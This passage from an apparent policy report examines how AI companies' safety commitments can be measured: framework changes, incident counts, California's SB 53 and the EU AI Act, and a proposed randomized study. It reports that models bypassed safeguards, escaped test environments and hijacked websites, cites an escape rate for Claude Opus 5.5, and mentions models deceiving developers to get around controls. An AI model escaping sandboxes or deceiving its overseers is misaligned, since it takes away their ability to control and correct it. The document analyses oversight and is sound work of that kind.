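Zhu also reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments; with these included, slightly under half of all changes were for the worse. Neither percentage shows whether frameworks became weaker overall, because a count gives every commitment equal weight, and a new promise to publish a summary would not make up for the loss of a promise to pause.

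The method has weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, did the first round of classification and most of the checks, and no person except Zhu classified the changes independently. The AI checks often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change or only hinted at it. They agreed much more often on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable.

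An assessor who reads only a company's current framework will miss any weakening the company did not announce. Scores from different years may therefore measure compliance with different promises. Zhu's collection lets assessors check companies against older versions, but it has gaps. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance lists the changes in each of its four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the list.

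### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

Incident counts might seem a better test of safety than documents. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things such as bypass safeguards, escape from test environments or hijack websites. Mills's sources said the total could still grow well beyond that.

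The figure combines incidents from real use with incidents from tests that the companies had designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also includes both successful and failed attempts by the models. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

The figure also has no denominator. Mills notes that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, the same model would produce about 15 incidents in a thousand runs and about 1,500 in a hundred thousand.

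An invented comparison shows how misleading a ranking could be:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 100 runs | 1 | 4 |

Company A has five times as many incidents as the other company, but its models misbehave a quarter as often, so ranking the two by number of incidents would reward the company that tested less. Even the rates would be comparable only if both companies ran equally difficult tests and looked equally hard for problems.

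Counts of disclosed incidents have the same problem. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) points out that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in the preceding weeks, compared with tens of thousands overall. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share OpenAI disclosed, because the larger one covers more than one company and includes failed attempts.

Public incident databases do not fill the gaps in compliance data. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database logged 233 cases in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That rise may reflect wider use of AI or more press attention rather than more dangerous models. The OECD's monitor was recording more than 300 cases a month, roughly ten times as many, so the two evidently measure different things.

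An AI equivalent of the nuclear industry's shutdown figures would separate tests designed to provoke misbehaviour from ordinary use, count attempted and successful misbehaviour separately, and divide each count by the number of tasks the models performed.

### What new laws will make public

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

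The definition covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. It does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it, so most of the incidents Mills described would probably not qualify. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law does not define "discover".

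The public will see little of what companies report to California. From 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, but the summary will be anonymous and aggregated. It may show how many incidents the state reviewed, but not which company had the most. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, and these summaries are confidential.

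SB 53 will make it easier to tell whether companies publish safety reports on time. It requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of its safety assessments, before releasing the model. The White House commitments set no such deadline. Researchers can now compare the report date with the release date for every model the law covers and calculate how often each company was late.

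European regulators will also learn much more than the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but does not require anyone to publish the reports. Under the Code of Practice, as Zhu explains, companies must send the AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, with a record of how and why it changed. The office could therefore count unannounced changes for every company that signed the safety chapter.

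### What each industry's data cover

| Source of data | What it covers | Who must report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Toxics Release Inventory | Each plant's yearly emissions of listed chemicals | Every plant above certain sizes, whether or not its owner belongs to Responsible Care | The EPA, though companies report their own figures |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care audits | Whether a company has a management system | Members | Accredited auditors hired by the company |
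| Nuclear: federal reports | Shutdowns and other safety events | Every operator | NRC inspectors |
| Nuclear: INPO grades | How well each plant performs | Every operator, as a member | INPO's teams, in confidence |
| AI: White House scores | What companies published about eight promises up to 2024 | Nobody, although companies promised to publish model reports | Academic researchers, from public documents |
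| AI: Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose on 100 points | Nobody | Academic researchers |
| AI: AI Safety Index | Documents, test results and survey answers | Nobody | Seven reviewers chosen by the Future of Life Institute |
| AI: SB 53 incident reports | Critical safety incidents | Developers of models above the computing threshold | California, which publishes only totals |

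In both the chemical and nuclear industries, every company must contribute to at least one data source that measures something other than paperwork. For AI, only the SB 53 reports come close, and because they are anonymous, researchers will not be able to use them to compare companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not.

### A study that could measure the effect of a commitment

A researcher could find out whether a commitment changes conduct, but would have to start before anyone signed. Suppose 20 developers are willing to promise that an outside group will test every major model before release. The organisers choose ten at random to sign immediately, and the other ten sign a year later. Because all 20 were willing and the order was random, the two groups should not differ systematically in how much they care about safety, which removes the selection effect that complicated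 the chemical studies.

Inspectors with access to internal records would collect the same facts about both groups:

| Variable | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether outsiders tested the final version before release | This is the promise itself |
| How long they had, and whether the company fixed what they found | A company could keep the promise with a token test |
| Whether a rival had released a similar model in the previous three months | Shows whether the promise holds when keeping it is costly |
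| A safety practice the promise does not mention, such as protecting model weights | Shows whether companies improved only where they had promised to, or neglected other work |
| Size, revenue, model capability and applicable laws | Lets researchers check that the groups are similar |

The records should go back at least a year before the companies first heard of the proposal, because some might start preparing as soon as negotiations began. The main comparison would cover the year in which only one group had signed. For example, if outside testing rose from 40 to 70 per cent of releases among early signatories, and from 40 to 60 per cent among companies that had yet to sign, the promise would have added 10 percentage points. A government that looked only at the signatories would have attributed the full 30-point rise to the promise. When the second group signed, researchers could see whether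 its testing rose in the same way.

Twenty companies is a small sample, even though it would include most of the important developers. If the change in testing typically varied by about 25 percentage points between companies, the study could not reliably distinguish an effect smaller than about 23 points from chance. The 10-point effect estimated in the example could therefore be due to chance. Counting each release as a separate case would not help much, because releases by the same company tend to be similar.

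Other problems would remain. Companies that were waiting to sign might copy their rivals' testing, which would make the promise look less effective than it was. Both groups might behave better because inspectors were watching, so the study would measure only what a promise adds when inspection already exists. A second team should also recheck a random share of the inspectors' findings, as in Gujarat. Even a clear result would only show an effect on testing, because the disasters that testing should prevent are too rare for the study to measure.

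Leading developers might refuse to sign at randomly assigned times. A weaker version of the study could compare the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026 with others, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that did not. The auditors that the signatories must hire by 31 December could reconstruct the previous year from existing records, if the companies keep them. The two groups would still differ in ways that are hard to adjust for, and the non-signatories do not have to open their records. But release dates and the dates of safety reports are public for both groups, so researchers could start with those without anyone's permission.
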